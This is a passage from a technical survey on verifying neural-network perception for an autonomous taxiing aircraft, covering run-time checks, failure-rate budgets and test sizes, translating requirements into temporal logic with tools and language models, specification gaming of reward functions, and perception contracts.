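Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a run-time check, a set of rules describing neuron values inside the network that tend to go with wrong outputs. If an image fails the check, the system takes another one, and after a fixed number of failures in a row it aborts or switches to a fail-safe state. In the data, 9,125 images (82.1%) passed. A hand calculation from the published model, not reported in the paper, gives a probability of leaving the taxiway in the first three moves of roughly 0.9% without the check and 0.4% with it. For turning too far, the probabilities are roughly 1.7% and 0.8%. The check therefore roughly halves the risk, at least over a few moves, but the risk is still thousands of times higher than one in a million.

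The check also interrupts runs. If the system ended a run after three failures in a row, and each image had an independent 17.9% chance of failing, it would stop at about 0.6% of readings. With one reading per second, nearly two thirds of three-minute runs would end early.

Independence is doubtful for the images, as it was for the seconds at the start of this section. The Markov chain draws a fresh estimate at each step, regardless of whether the last one was wrong. In a real run, consecutive images have the same light and shadows, so a network that misreads one is likely to misread the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues state that they assume the distribution of images stays fixed over time and the test images are independent samples from it. They name relaxing this assumption as a challenge for later research.

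### Bright and dark

A follow-up from 2025, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, relaxes it in part. It divides the images into bright and dark ones and builds a separate table for each. The network classifies the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. Among dark images of an aircraft in the middle and pointing straight, it put 621 in the class for a turned aircraft and 499 in the correct class.

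The light now stays the same for a scenario of 20 steps and may then change. The table gives the highest probability of exceeding 8 m or 35° within two scenarios, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting in the middle and pointing straight.

| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 0.030 |
| Bright, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark, then bright | 0.368 |
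| Dark, then dark | 0.551 |
| Drawn afresh at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of the earlier method, which pools all images in one table. This result is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxies only in good light and little more than half the correct value for one that taxies only in the dark. An operator relying on the pooled figure might reject the system, even though restricting it to daylight would remove most of the risk.

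In service, nobody knows the sequence of bright and dark stretches in advance. For this case, the follow-up proves an upper bound of

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

for any sequence of k scenarios, where ε is the highest probability of an error in one scenario. The formula looks like the calculation for independent seconds, but it rests on something better. The proof requires a condition on where the aircraft is likely to be at the start of a scenario, and software checks that an aircraft which gets through the scenario without an error meets the same condition again. The bound ε then applies afresh each time, with no assumption of independence between scenarios. With bright light throughout and ε = 0.01, nine scenarios (180 steps) have an error probability of at most 8.6%. If bright and dark may alternate in any order, ε is 0.306, and the bound reaches 84% after only five scenarios.

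These numbers are very high for an aircraft, and the follow-up advises treating them with caution because the model divides the taxiway into a few coarse steps. The comparison between bright and dark is more reliable than any single value. The analysis also still assumes a fixed distribution within each scenario. An engineer can account for a change of light by adding a table for it, but the analysis does not cover snow or a dirty camera lens until someone collects images under those conditions.

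### Three million uneventful runs

Testing the complete system avoids these modelling assumptions, but it needs a very large number of runs. If the probability of an excursion is p, the probability of n independent operations without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support the claim that p is below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, a tester needs enough operations that a system exactly at the limit would get through all of them by luck only 5% of the time:

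n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 10⁻⁶) ≈ 3,000,000

At three minutes each, these operations would take 150,000 hours, or 17 years without a pause. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each taxiing 20 times a day, would need about four years. A single excursion during those operations would raise the number required to about 4.7 million. Strictly, the result applies only to the version of the network used in the runs, so a developer who retrains it has to argue that the old evidence still applies.

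The number of runs needed is inversely proportional to the permitted failure rate, so modest targets need few. *SAVER* (2024), a toolbox for checking neural networks by sampling, includes a taxiing example in which the aircraft starts 5 m from the line and taxies 100 m with random noise added to its camera images. The requirement has to hold with a probability of 90%, and 126 samples are enough for 99.9% confidence. Even if none of the roughly 4,000 simulations that Fremont and colleagues ran had ended off the runway, they would have supported a failure rate no lower than about 1 in 1,300.

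Simulators can make three million runs practical, but the result describes performance in simulation. It applies to the real runway only to the extent that the simulated images contain the real causes of failure in realistic proportions. At a target of 10⁻⁶, a cause that affects one run in 100,000 matters, and a developer could easily leave it out of the simulation.

The alternative is to split the target along the chain of events. Suppose an excursion requires both a violation of the tracking limit and a failure of emergency braking. If no more than one operation in 10,000 breaks the limit, and braking then fails no more than once in 100 times, the probability of an excursion is at most 10⁻⁶ per operation. Supporting the first figure takes about 30,000 operations without a violation, and the second about 300 successful brakings. Together that is about a hundredth of the testing needed to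 support the whole target directly. An engineer can continue the division down to the network itself. This method relies on an assumption about how the two failures are related. The 300 brakings have to happen under the conditions in which aircraft break the limit, because a wet runway at dusk might both hide the markings and lengthen the braking distance. Denney and Pai acknowledge that people may reasonably doubt any quantitative method for events this rare. Their risk ratio partly avoids the difficulty, since an operator can often tell that a risk has risen by half without knowing its absolute size.

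## Translating with software and checking the result

Specialists wrote all the formulas in the previous sections by hand, and some contain mistakes, such as the missing absolute-value bars in the centerline condition that Fremont and colleagues printed. Software can instead generate a formula by rule from a form with fixed fields, or a language model can translate a requirement typed in ordinary English.

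### Structured English

FRET, NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, accepts requirements in a restricted English with up to six fields. Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, in *Automated Translation of Natural Language Requirements to Runtime Monitors*, connect it to two other tools, so that a requirement entered in the form becomes a program that can run on board. Every requirement needs a component, the word "shall" and a response. Scope, condition and timing are optional. The centerline requirement could look like this:

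| Field | Entry | Wording it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in taxi mode | none |
| Condition | (empty) | none |
| Component | the aircraft | "the system" |
| Shall | shall | "shall" |
| Timing | always | none |
| Response | satisfy (cte <= 5 & cte >= -5) | "not deviate from the centerline more than 5 m" |

Read from top to bottom, the entries form a sentence again, and its formula amounts to

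□ (taxi → |cte| ≤ 5)

where the arrow means "implies". The new sentence is close to the old one, but the author had to supply the scope and the timing, and had to decide that no particular event triggers the requirement. That is probably the main benefit of the form for such a simple case. (An author in a hurry can still leave the timing empty, and then the tool's default applies.)

An example from Perez and colleagues shows why few people want to write the formulas themselves. If the airspeed in flight is below 100 m/s, the autopilot has to bring it back to at least 100 m/s within 10 seconds to prevent a stall. FRET's formula for this requirement contains "airspeed" 16 times. The formula refers only to the past because an onboard monitor can't use future data.

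A person must still translate the sentence into the fields, and even in this example some of the meaning is lost. The sentence assigns the recovery to the autopilot, but the fields name "the aircraft" as the component and require only that the airspeed be at least 100, so a flight in which the autopilot fails and the pilot recovers meets the requirement. FRET also treats the condition as an event. The 10 seconds start when the airspeed drops below 100, and a single moment at 100 or more within that time is enough. An aircraft could spend nearly the whole flight below the threshold without a violation if it briefly reached 100 m/s every nine seconds. FRET provides a diagram and a simulator for each requirement, which can help its author notice this.

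The author must also define the variables. In the example, "flight" means altitude > 0. If the altitude signal measures height above sea level, an aircraft parked in Denver counts as in flight because its altitude is about 1,650 m. Its airspeed is zero, so the monitor will report a violation after 10 seconds, even though the English sentence and the formula both look correct.

A tool called Ogma then automatically combines the formula with the variables, and Copilot (a NASA tool, unrelated to Microsoft's assistant) generates C code that runs in predictable time and memory. An engineer writes the function that the code calls when it detects a violation. Perez and colleagues tested the monitor in X-Plane by stalling an aircraft. It signaled a violation after 10 seconds below the threshold and kept signaling after the aircraft recovered, because the formula covers the whole flight so far and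 stays false after one violation. This works better for recording violations than for controlling a fallback, which also needs a signal that the danger is over. The monitor only shows whether a violation has occurred, so an engineer who wants the distance to the limit still has to compute f from the inequality in the response field.

### Free text and language models

Many engineers dislike forms. Meng, Lorch and colleagues, in *Transforming Natural Language Requirements to Formalism Using LLMs*, report from GE Aerospace that their company's own analysis tool gets too little use because its structured input is hard to write. Their alternative starts with free text. A language model first helps the engineer shorten the sentence and points out ambiguities. It then replaces the details with placeholders, translates what is left, and puts the system's own terms in place of the placeholders. For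 the centerline requirement, the steps could be:

1. While [P1], [P2] shall not exceed 5 m.
2. □ (P1 → P2 ≤ 5)
3. □ (taxi → |cte| ≤ 5)

A last step turns the formula back into English for the engineer to read.

Such a translation can fail in three ways that need separate tests. The output may not be a valid formula, for instance because a bracket is missing. It may be valid but have the wrong logic, such as "eventually" in place of "always". Or the logic may be right, but P2 may stand for the wrong signal or the 5 may be the wrong number.

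Software can rule out the first failure completely. The translator in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) selects each part of the formula from a list of allowed options instead of generating text, so every output is well formed. The translator is also small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi. But a well-formed formula may still not be equivalent to the one the user intended, which is how the paper defines accuracy. The translator also can't produce a formula that the options can't express, however clearly the user describes it.

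The other two failures can have very different rates. English, Walker and colleagues (2025) measured both in *GinSign*, using instructions in linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of signal temporal logic in which every statement is just true or false at each step. They compared GinSign with Lang2LTL, an earlier translator for robots.

| Share of correct translations | Traffic light | Search and rescue | Warehouse |
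|---|---|---|---|
| Lang2LTL, logic only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lang2LTL, logic and system terms | 73.6% | 59.0% | 38.8% |
| GinSign, logic only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign, logic and system terms | 98.3% | 93.4% | 95.0% |

The warehouse was hardest because people there use different words from those in the system, such as "bookbag" for an item listed as a backpack. GinSign has the model choose from a list of the system's actions, then shows it only the objects that fit that action, so the model never has to search the whole vocabulary at once.

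For the taxiing aircraft, the list of signals might contain the actual cte, the network's estimate of it, and perhaps separate values for the nose wheel and the centre of the aircraft. All fit the words "deviate from the centerline". If the formula uses the estimate instead of the actual value, its logic is still correct, but it evaluates to −5 for the aircraft that taxies 5.4 m off the line in the earlier example. GinSign doesn't yet handle numbers or time limits, so its scores don't show how often a translator would get "5 m" or "10 seconds" right.

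### Numbers, units and scores

*ReasonSTL* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with the numbers in a requirement. Its four-billion-parameter language model, which a company can run on its own computers, uses ordinary programs for the arithmetic, such as converting 10,000 feet to 3,048 m or half an hour to 1,800 seconds, and then builds the formula from the results. To test the system, Ye, Li and colleagues made STL-Bench, a set of 28,880 pairs of sentences and formulas in English and Chinese. They generated each formula from a template, then had another language model write a sentence for it.

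A translation counts as correct on STL-Bench if it matches the stored formula in structure, signals, thresholds and times. ReasonSTL achieved this for 51% of the English sentences and 47% of the Chinese ones. Because a formula can be right without matching, people also judged 100 translations per language by meaning. For English, the two scores were:

| Model | Automatic match | Judged by people |
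|---|---|---|
| ReasonSTL | 51% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 31% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 53% |

The three perform equally well when their formulas are judged by meaning, within the margin of error for 100 cases. ReasonSTL's large lead in the first column seems to come mostly from having learned how STL-Bench names signals and arranges formulas. All three still mistranslated about half of the sentences, although newer general models may do better.

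The automatic match can also accept wrong formulas, because it ignores differences of up to 0.1 in thresholds and times. This is harmless for a limit of 5 m, but a heading limit of 5° is 0.087 radians, so a formula that allowed 0.18 radians (more than 10°) would count as correct.

*Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026) tested models on a different set of 500 requirements, written by experts on subjects such as driver assistance and drones. Four strong models translated between 81% and 89% of them correctly at the first attempt. These figures can't be compared directly with the 51% above, because both the sentences and the scoring differ.

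Ye and Yin then added a feedback loop in which the user checks each formula. A program translates the formula back into English without access to the original sentence, so it can't use that sentence to correct a mistake in the formula. The user accepts the translation or says what is wrong, for up to ten rounds. In one of their examples, the user wanted a projector blind to stay closed for the next five minutes. In the translation, the blind would be closed "at some point" in that time. The user objected, and the model replaced "eventually" with "always" in the formula.

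With the loop, the four strong models reached 98% to 99%. An automated judge played the user in this test and also decided which translations succeeded, but experts who reviewed 634 accepted formulas confirmed 629 of them. One of the strong models got 88% instead of 98% when it was told only that its formula was wrong and that it should try again. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, hardly improved, from 6.8% to 7.8%, because it kept repeating its mistakes.

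*NeuroSTAR* (Saha, Woodlief and colleagues, 2026) works without a user. Two language models produce four candidate formulas for one sentence. Software converts the candidates into automata, which are step-by-step machines that accept or reject a run, and finds short runs that some candidates accept and others reject. A language model then decides whether the sentence permits each of these runs, and the candidates are revised accordingly. The premise is that judging one concrete run is easier than writing a correct formula. If all four candidates agree from the start, the process stops, even if all four are wrong.

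NeuroSTAR translated 88% and 76% of sentences correctly on two older test sets. Its scores rose to 96% and 100% after Saha and colleagues removed sentences with an ambiguous order of events, so much of the apparent error came from the sentences themselves. For example, "first go to A, then to B" doesn't settle whether the robot may pass through B on the way to A. Plain prompting with a few examples got 93% and 97% on the reduced sets, so the runs account for only three points on each. The audit also found test formulas that were wrong or trivially true, and in another set, 76% of the test pairs also appeared in the training data.

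Saha and colleagues also tried translating 108 sections of Virginia's driving law. These sections average 273 words, compared with nine for the requirements in one of the test sets. No correct formulas exist for these sections, so reviewers looked at the shortest run that each formula forbids and judged whether it really breaks the law. It did for 89 of 106 formulas. The other 17, about one in six, were wrong in the reviewers' judgement, and others may be wrong too, because the reviewers checked only one run per formula.

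### What the author has to supply

Suppose the requirement is "the aircraft shall stay close to the centerline while taxiing". Published limits for this task range from 1.5 to 8 m, and the requirement doesn't specify which to use. A language model can easily write 5 m into the formula, perhaps because a paper used that number. The formula will be well formed and its logic may be correct, but nobody has decided that 5 m is safe.

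Ye and Yin likewise point out that no translator, however skilled, can recover a threshold that is missing from the written requirement. Their test set contains 43 requirements with missing information, and for these the system has to ask for what is missing without suggesting a value. The answers came from corrected sentences that experts had written beforehand, so the 98% to 99% result depends on the user knowing the missing value.

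A requirement with a number can be just as incomplete. The 5 m requirement doesn't specify the point to measure from or the permitted duration. These gaps are harder to notice because the sentence is easy to translate. A translator can produce |cte| ≤ 5 without asking for clarification, and the restatement will read exactly like the original.

### Can people check a formula by reading it?

People did poorly in one study of whether they can check a formula by reading it. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people, some of whom knew formal methods, requirements in signal temporal logic for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid. The participants had to decide whether an agent that met the requirements would stay out of harm and complete its task. On average they were right 45% of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. They tended to approve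 the requirements, which made them better at recognizing adequate ones and worse at catching inadequate ones. They were also often overconfident, especially those who already knew formal methods.

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misread linear temporal logic. Over two years, they ran three written surveys and one round of think-aloud interviews with students and researchers. The tasks were to put formulas into English, write formulas for English sentences, and decide whether a formula holds on a given run. Participants made the most errors when writing formulas from English. A typical error is to leave out "always", so that |cte| ≤ 5 applies only to the first moment of the run. Another is to forget that "A until B" requires B to happen at some point.

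Ye and Yin restate the formula in English, so users don't have to read the notation. In their study with real users, seven models each translated 40 requirements, and participants accepted a formula in 202 of the 280 sessions. With the four strong models, they accepted one in 154 of 160. These figures measure acceptance, which may differ from correctness given the readiness to approve that Siu and colleagues found. When Ye and Yin made their automated judge wrongly accept 10% of bad formulas, one of the weaker models appeared to improve from 76% to 92%, while the share of correct formulas fell to 62.5%. The strongest models lost only about two points because they produced fewer bad formulas to accept.

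Readers can miss what a formula allows even when its restatement is faithful. The relaxed requirement from the Boeing tests can be faithfully restated as "at some moment in the next 10 seconds, the aircraft comes within 1.5 m of the centerline and stays there". Most readers would accept that without noticing that an aircraft could leave the pavement in the first few seconds and still pass.

### Checking with example runs

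An engineer can show the author of the requirement such runs directly. The author doesn't need to know any logic, only whether a given run is acceptable. For □ (|cte| ≤ 5), a first set might be:

| Run | Highest f | Verdict of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Taxies 4.9 m from the line for three minutes | −0.1 | pass |
| Swerves to 5.1 m for half a second, then returns | +0.1 | fail |
| Ends 3 m from the line, pointing 30° outward at 25 knots | −2.0 | pass |
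| Pulls over to 6 m to let another vehicle pass | +1.0 | fail |
| Stands on the centerline for three minutes | −5.0 | pass |

If the author objects to any of these verdicts, the formula doesn't match what the author intended. The first two runs differ by 20 cm and fall on either side of the limit, yet most people would probably call the second one better. If the author agrees, the requirement needs a rule about duration. The engineer should hide the verdicts until the author has judged the runs, because people tend to approve an answer they have already seen.

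Reviewing randomly chosen runs is a poor use of an expert's time. If the expert and the formula agree on 60 random runs, that only supports a disagreement rate below about 5%, and most of those runs will be far from the limit. A better approach, suggested by the method in NeuroSTAR, is to write down two plausible formulas and look for runs on which they differ. Programs that search for failing runs can do this unchanged if the engineer gives them the formula "A implies B", since a run fails it when it satisfies A and violates B. If A is "within 10 seconds, reach 1.5 m and stay there" and B is "always within 1.5 m", the search would find runs like the earlier one that starts 4 m out and recovers after two seconds. The expert then decides whether such a run is a success, which rules out one of the two formulas.

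Next, the engineer varies the numbers. The same recorded run passes A with 0.1 m to spare. Cutting the permitted time from 10 seconds to 2 doesn't change the verdict, but cutting the limit from 1.5 m to 1.3 m does, because the aircraft drifts out to 1.4 m at the end. Repeating this over a few thousand stored runs shows which numbers need careful justification. If moving the limit from 5 m to 4.5 m changes three verdicts in a thousand, the choice between them hardly matters, but if it changes three hundred, the author needs a good reason for choosing 5 m.

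### Passing by doing nothing

An aircraft that stands on the centerline has the best possible score, and it is useless. The centerline requirement says only what the aircraft must not do, and standing still is a sure way of not doing it. The Collins Aerospace design for the taxiing aircraft therefore also asks for few unnecessary stops. Written as a formula, a requirement for progress could be

◇[0,240] (distance ≥ 1000)

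which gives the aircraft four minutes to cover a kilometre that takes 200 seconds at 5 m/s. The word "unnecessary" is harder to formalize. A stop for crossing traffic is necessary, and a stop because the network can't find the markings may be too, so the engineer has to list the reasons that count or allow some extra time for them.

A requirement with a condition passes whenever the condition doesn't occur. "In low visibility, taxi at no more than 5 m/s" passes on every clear day, whatever the speed. If nobody connected the visibility signal, it passes in fog as well. An engineer can catch this by counting the test runs that triggered the condition and treating a count of zero as no evidence that the system meets the requirement.

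Short recordings cause a similar problem. A recording that ends at second 8 has no samples for checking "from second 10 on, always within 1.5 m". *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that "always" over an empty interval is true, with infinite robustness. Under this convention, if the simulator stops recording when the aircraft hits something, a crash at second 8 gets a perfect score. The version that starts with "eventually" uses the last sample instead, so two formulas that are equivalent on long runs can give opposite results on short ones.

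Software can detect a formula that is true on every possible run, as one of NeuroSTAR's formulas for Virginia's driving law was. This check won't flag the centerline requirement, because an aircraft can break it. A person or a search program has to find the case of the parked aircraft.

### Training on the function

Training searches for the behavior that earns the highest reward. Suppose an engineer trains a controller that sets both steering and speed, and rewards it with the margin at the worst moment, 5 − max|cte|, where |cte| is the aircraft's distance from the centerline in meters. A run along the whole runway that strays at most 0.8 m from the line earns 4.2. Standing still on the line earns 5, so the better the training works, the more likely the controller is to leave the aircraft parked.

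If the engineer instead trains the network and computes cte from its own estimates, a network that outputs zero for every image gets the best possible score. A tester would find either problem only by happening to try a parked aircraft or a broken network. Training changes the system to get the best score, so exploiting a gap in the function that no tester found can become the system's normal behavior.

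Zeng and colleagues generate dangerous traffic scenes for testing and training self-driving software, and they specify each scene in signal temporal logic. One part of the specification requires another car (the attacker) to cut in at an unsafe gap, and the other requires the car under test to respond safely. When an optimizer adjusts both cars at once to satisfy both parts, it can make the car under test safer by moving the attacker back, which removes the danger from the scene. Optimizing the attacker against a car that is already braking also fails. In one example, the attacker chased the braking car, cut in and stopped dead, so that a car that hadn't reacted would have hit it. The automatic check rejected the scene because the specification required an unsafe gap, not a collision.

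Zeng and colleagues solved this by stating which car each clause may change. The optimizer first sets the attack against a car that hasn't reacted, and only then works out the response. The rate of valid scenes was 0.14 higher than with an objective whose weights were tuned separately for each type of scene. They judged validity independently of the specification, because the optimizer had already tried to satisfy the specification and the figure would otherwise mean little.

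They also trained driving software on the scenes, and it then failed less often in critical situations. How much it improved depended on a single number in one clause, the time gap that the responding car had to keep. A taxiing controller trained on f would likewise learn the 5 m, whether or not anyone had a good reason for it. The engineer testing it afterwards will need measures that were not used in training, such as the number of stops, the time to reach the end of the runway and the distance from the outer wheel to the edge of the pavement.

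## Deriving a requirement for the learned component

The 5 m requirement limits the aircraft's position but doesn't specify how accurate the network must be. An engineer can't take an accuracy figure directly from it, because the same error has different consequences in different places. Suppose a wheel leaves the pavement when |cte| reaches 6.5 m, as in the earlier example, an automatic brake acts when the estimated |cte| reaches 6 m, and the network underestimates |cte| by 1 m. This error is harmless close to the centerline, but near the edge it delays the brake until the actual |cte| is 7 m, half a metre past the point where the wheel leaves the pavement.

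The effect also depends on the controller. In the three-line model of the closed loop, with the steering rule φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂, let b be a constant error in the estimate of cte (in metres) and c a constant error in the estimate of heading (in degrees). The aircraft settles on a line parallel to the centerline where the steering angle is zero, which is at

p = −(b + 0.59 c)

A constant error of 1 m in the position estimate therefore puts the aircraft 1 m off the line, and a constant error of 5° in the heading estimate puts it about 3 m off. Errors with opposite signs partly cancel. If the cte estimate alternates each second between 1 m too high and 1 m too low, the aircraft stays within 10 cm of the line. Yet on a set of test images, the network with the constant 1 m error and the one with the alternating error have the same average absolute error.

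Asaadi and colleagues treated the taxiing network as a sensor but had no accuracy requirement to test it against. They trained a statistical model to predict, for each image, a probability distribution of the network's error. In conditions like those in the training data, 68% of the actual errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction and 91% within two, close to the theoretical 68% and 95%. The predicted uncertainty rose noticeably in fog and in the evening. These results describe the size of the errors without setting an acceptable limit, and they left the link to the aircraft's position for later work.

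### From a risk budget to a miss rate

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives a numerical requirement for a simpler component. Its example is a system that warns the crew when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network checks each camera image for a sign. A conventional program then confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, not necessarily consecutive.

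The budget comes from a safety assessment of the whole system. Pilots are still expected to see the signs themselves, so a failed warning counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance accepts a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. The assessment allocates 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the network misses. Halving this, mainly because an average flight encounters two signs, leaves 2 × 10⁻⁴, which Pai uses as the limit per taxi operation. (It is 200 times looser than the target level of safety in the runway example, where no pilot is steering.)

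The 12 images follow from the aircraft's speed. At 30 knots (15.4 m/s), the aircraft travels 46 m while a pilot takes 3 seconds to react, and braking at 6 m/s² takes another 20 m. The system has to detect a sign from no more than 85 m away, which leaves about 19 m for detection. The aircraft covers that distance in 1.2 seconds, so 12 images means a rate of roughly ten per second.

The program fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in at least 7 of the 12 images. If q is the probability of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the binomial formula gives

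P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · qⁱ · (1 − q)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. With q = 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms bring the total to 5.0 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the budget. With q = 0.124, the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, which is all of it. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in tests and treats 0.124 as the most the system can tolerate.

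These rates look generous, and they depend heavily on the confirmation rule. The same formula gives a maximum miss rate of about 0.17 if the program needs five detections and 0.08 if it needs seven. If one detection were enough, a network could miss almost half of all images and stay within the budget, but every false detection would set off a warning. Pai's derivation leaves out false detections, which he says makes the requirements too optimistic. An earlier study of the same braking system used a different formula and got a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections. Under the binomial formula, that combination has a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴, twice Pai's budget.

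The gap between 0.1 and 0.124 also determines the size of the test. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a sample is likely to be from the true average, gives the number of independent samples as

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the largest acceptable difference and δ the accepted probability of exceeding it. Pai sets ε to half the gap, 0.012, and δ to 0.001. The result is 7.60 / 0.000288, or 26,393 samples. He notes that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution. The usual approximation with a normal distribution would need only about 7,000.

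One of Pai's ten requirements, which limits the proportion of misses among the 12 images to 0.187, is harder to use than the others. The limit is the average plus one standard deviation for a network with q = 0.1. Read literally, it allows two misses per sign but not three. A network that exactly meets the required miss rate would have three or more misses on 11% of approaches, even if the images were independent, so the limit makes sense only as a long-term average.

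### Twelve images of one sign

At ten images per second, the aircraft moves 1.5 m between images. All 12 images show the same sign in the same light, so misses tend to persist, as the taxiing network's errors do. The tolerable miss rate therefore depends heavily on the assumption that misses are independent. If the budget were 10⁻⁶ instead of 2 × 10⁻⁴, the tolerable rate would fall only from 12.4% to about 5.5%, because the formula treats the seven misses as independent events.

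In this constructed example, low sun causes glare on 1% of approaches and raises the network's miss rate on them to 0.9. The miss rate on the other approaches is slightly below 0.1, so the average stays at 0.1.

| Approaches | Share of all approaches | Misses per image | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 1% | 0.9 | 99.9% |
| Without glare | 99% | 0.092 | 0.003% |
| Together | 100% | 0.1 | 1.0% |

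The network meets the per-image requirement, but the system still misses one sign in a hundred, which is 50 times the allowed rate. A test on 26,393 randomly chosen images would measure a miss rate of about 10%, and the network would pass.

Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are correlated, so the condition for using the binomial formula is not met, but says he uses the formula only to define the requirements. The resulting figures meet the budget by construction, and engineers must then verify the component on realistic, correlated data. He also argues that random misses lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst, one that is always wrong. Any network that verifiably meets the requirements would then also meet the budget.

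The part about verification is correct. Pai's list of requirements includes the budget itself, at most 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation, and a test on whole approaches would show that the network in the example exceeds it. But then the test of the budget provides the guarantee, and the per-image figure adds nothing. A miss rate of 0.1 is not sufficient to meet the budget, as the glare shows, and it is not necessary either. A network that missed exactly every second image would have a miss rate of 0.5 and still detect every sign six times out of 12. The 0.1 is best treated as a target for the people who train the network.

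Testing the budget directly doesn't take much more data. About 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would support a rate below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, and about 34,500 would support it with 99.9%. Neither number depends on how the images within an approach are related. The 26,393 samples in Pai's calculation also have to be independent, so a tester who took only one image from each approach would need 26,393 approaches. The budget also limits how common a condition that defeats the network may be. If the network meets the 0.1 rate everywhere else, glare that hides the sign completely may affect no more than about one approach in 6,700.

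### Sets of allowed estimates

For the taxiing network, which outputs numbers and not detections, a requirement can take the form of a perception contract. It assigns to each actual state x a set M(x) of estimates that the network may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

1. Conformance: in every state x of a chosen region, and in every one of the chosen environmental conditions, the network's estimate lies in M(x).
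2. Correctness: if the estimate in each state may be any member of M(x), the closed loop still meets the safety requirement.

If both hold, and the region contains every state the system can reach, the real system is safe. Correctness involves only the set, the controller and the vehicle, so proof software can check it without analysing the network.

The steering rule above gives a simple example. Let M contain every estimate for which

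|b + 0.59 c| ≤ 4

where b and c are again the errors in cte and heading, but may now change from one second to the next. In the three-line model, an aircraft that starts on the centerline and parallel to it never gets more than about 4.1 m away, whatever order the errors come in. The contract is therefore correct for the 5 m requirement. It permits an error of 4 m in cte if the heading is right, or of 6° in heading if the cte is right, but not both at once with the same sign. A network that always puts the aircraft 5.4 m too far to the right doesn't conform.

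Larger sets make conformance easier but correctness harder. In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) fit the centre of each set to data, which captures any systematic bias in the network. They then make the set as large as the safety requirement allows, using software that analyses the controller's code. This guarantees correctness, and they measure how often the network conforms. In tests with a lane-keeping vehicle and an agricultural robot, conformance was over 90% under some conditions and poor in other parts of the state space.

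Li and colleagues take the size from data as well. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the number of samples with Hoeffding's inequality.
2. Sample states and environmental conditions, and run the network on each.
3. Fit the centre of the sets by ordinary regression.
4. Fit the radius so that a chosen share of the samples, say 96%, falls inside.
5. Check whether the closed loop is safe with these sets. If it isn't, narrow the range of conditions or states and start again, or report a case that violates the requirement.

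The result includes the conditions under which the proof holds, which is useful to an operator. For a system that lands an aircraft by camera from 2,300 m out, the method found conditions that could make the landing unsafe, such as a low sun. *Refining Perception Contracts* also applies the method to a drone that flies through a series of gates.

The proof requires conformance on every image, but data can support only a percentage. A taxiing network that processes one image per second with 95% conformance would leave its allowed set about every 20 seconds on average, and the proof doesn't cover a run in which that happens. The aircraft may well recover, as it does from the alternating errors above, but showing this needs a separate argument. The percentage also depends on the sampled conditions. *Robust Model Predictive Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles with Perception-based Observers*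 (2025) makes a similar assumption explicit: its error bound holds around states near the training data, where the errors are smaller.

### Using a contract in reverse

A contract starts from the actual state, which the system doesn't have while it is running. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) therefore goes the other way, from an estimate to a bound on its error. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use the set of all states that could have produced the estimate y:

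M⁻¹(y) = {x : y ∈ M(x)}

If the contract allows errors of up to 1 m and the estimated distance to the car in front is 20 m, the actual distance is between 19 and 21 m. The system gives the controller the riskiest distance in that range, 19 m.

Miao and colleagues prove that this keeps the vehicle safe if the network conforms to the contract, the controller is safe when it receives perfect information, and any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The last assumption is reasonable for the distance to a car in front, because braking hard enough for 19 m is also enough for 21 m. It fails for steering between two edges. If the vehicle could be 1 m to the left of the lane's centre or 1.2 m to the right, the controller steers left to suit the riskiest state, which is the wrong direction if the vehicle is actually on the left. Their example defines risk as the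 distance from the lane's centre, so it has this problem whenever the set of possible states includes both sides.

The method was tested in the driving simulator CARLA on 54 scenarios, which combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. A network trained on about 5,000 pairs of states and estimates produced the sets of possible states. With perfect information, the car completed all 54 scenarios safely. With the actual perception networks, it failed in the 45 scenarios with bad weather. The correction made 33 of those safe (73%), and driving took 2.8% longer on average than with perfect information.

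The overall figure hides a large difference between the controllers:

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Safe after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit (modified) | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley (modified) | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The roads, the weather and the perception networks were the same in each row, so whether the corrected perception was good enough depended on the controller. This is direct evidence that a network's accuracy figure is valid only for the system around it, though it comes from only 15 scenarios per controller.

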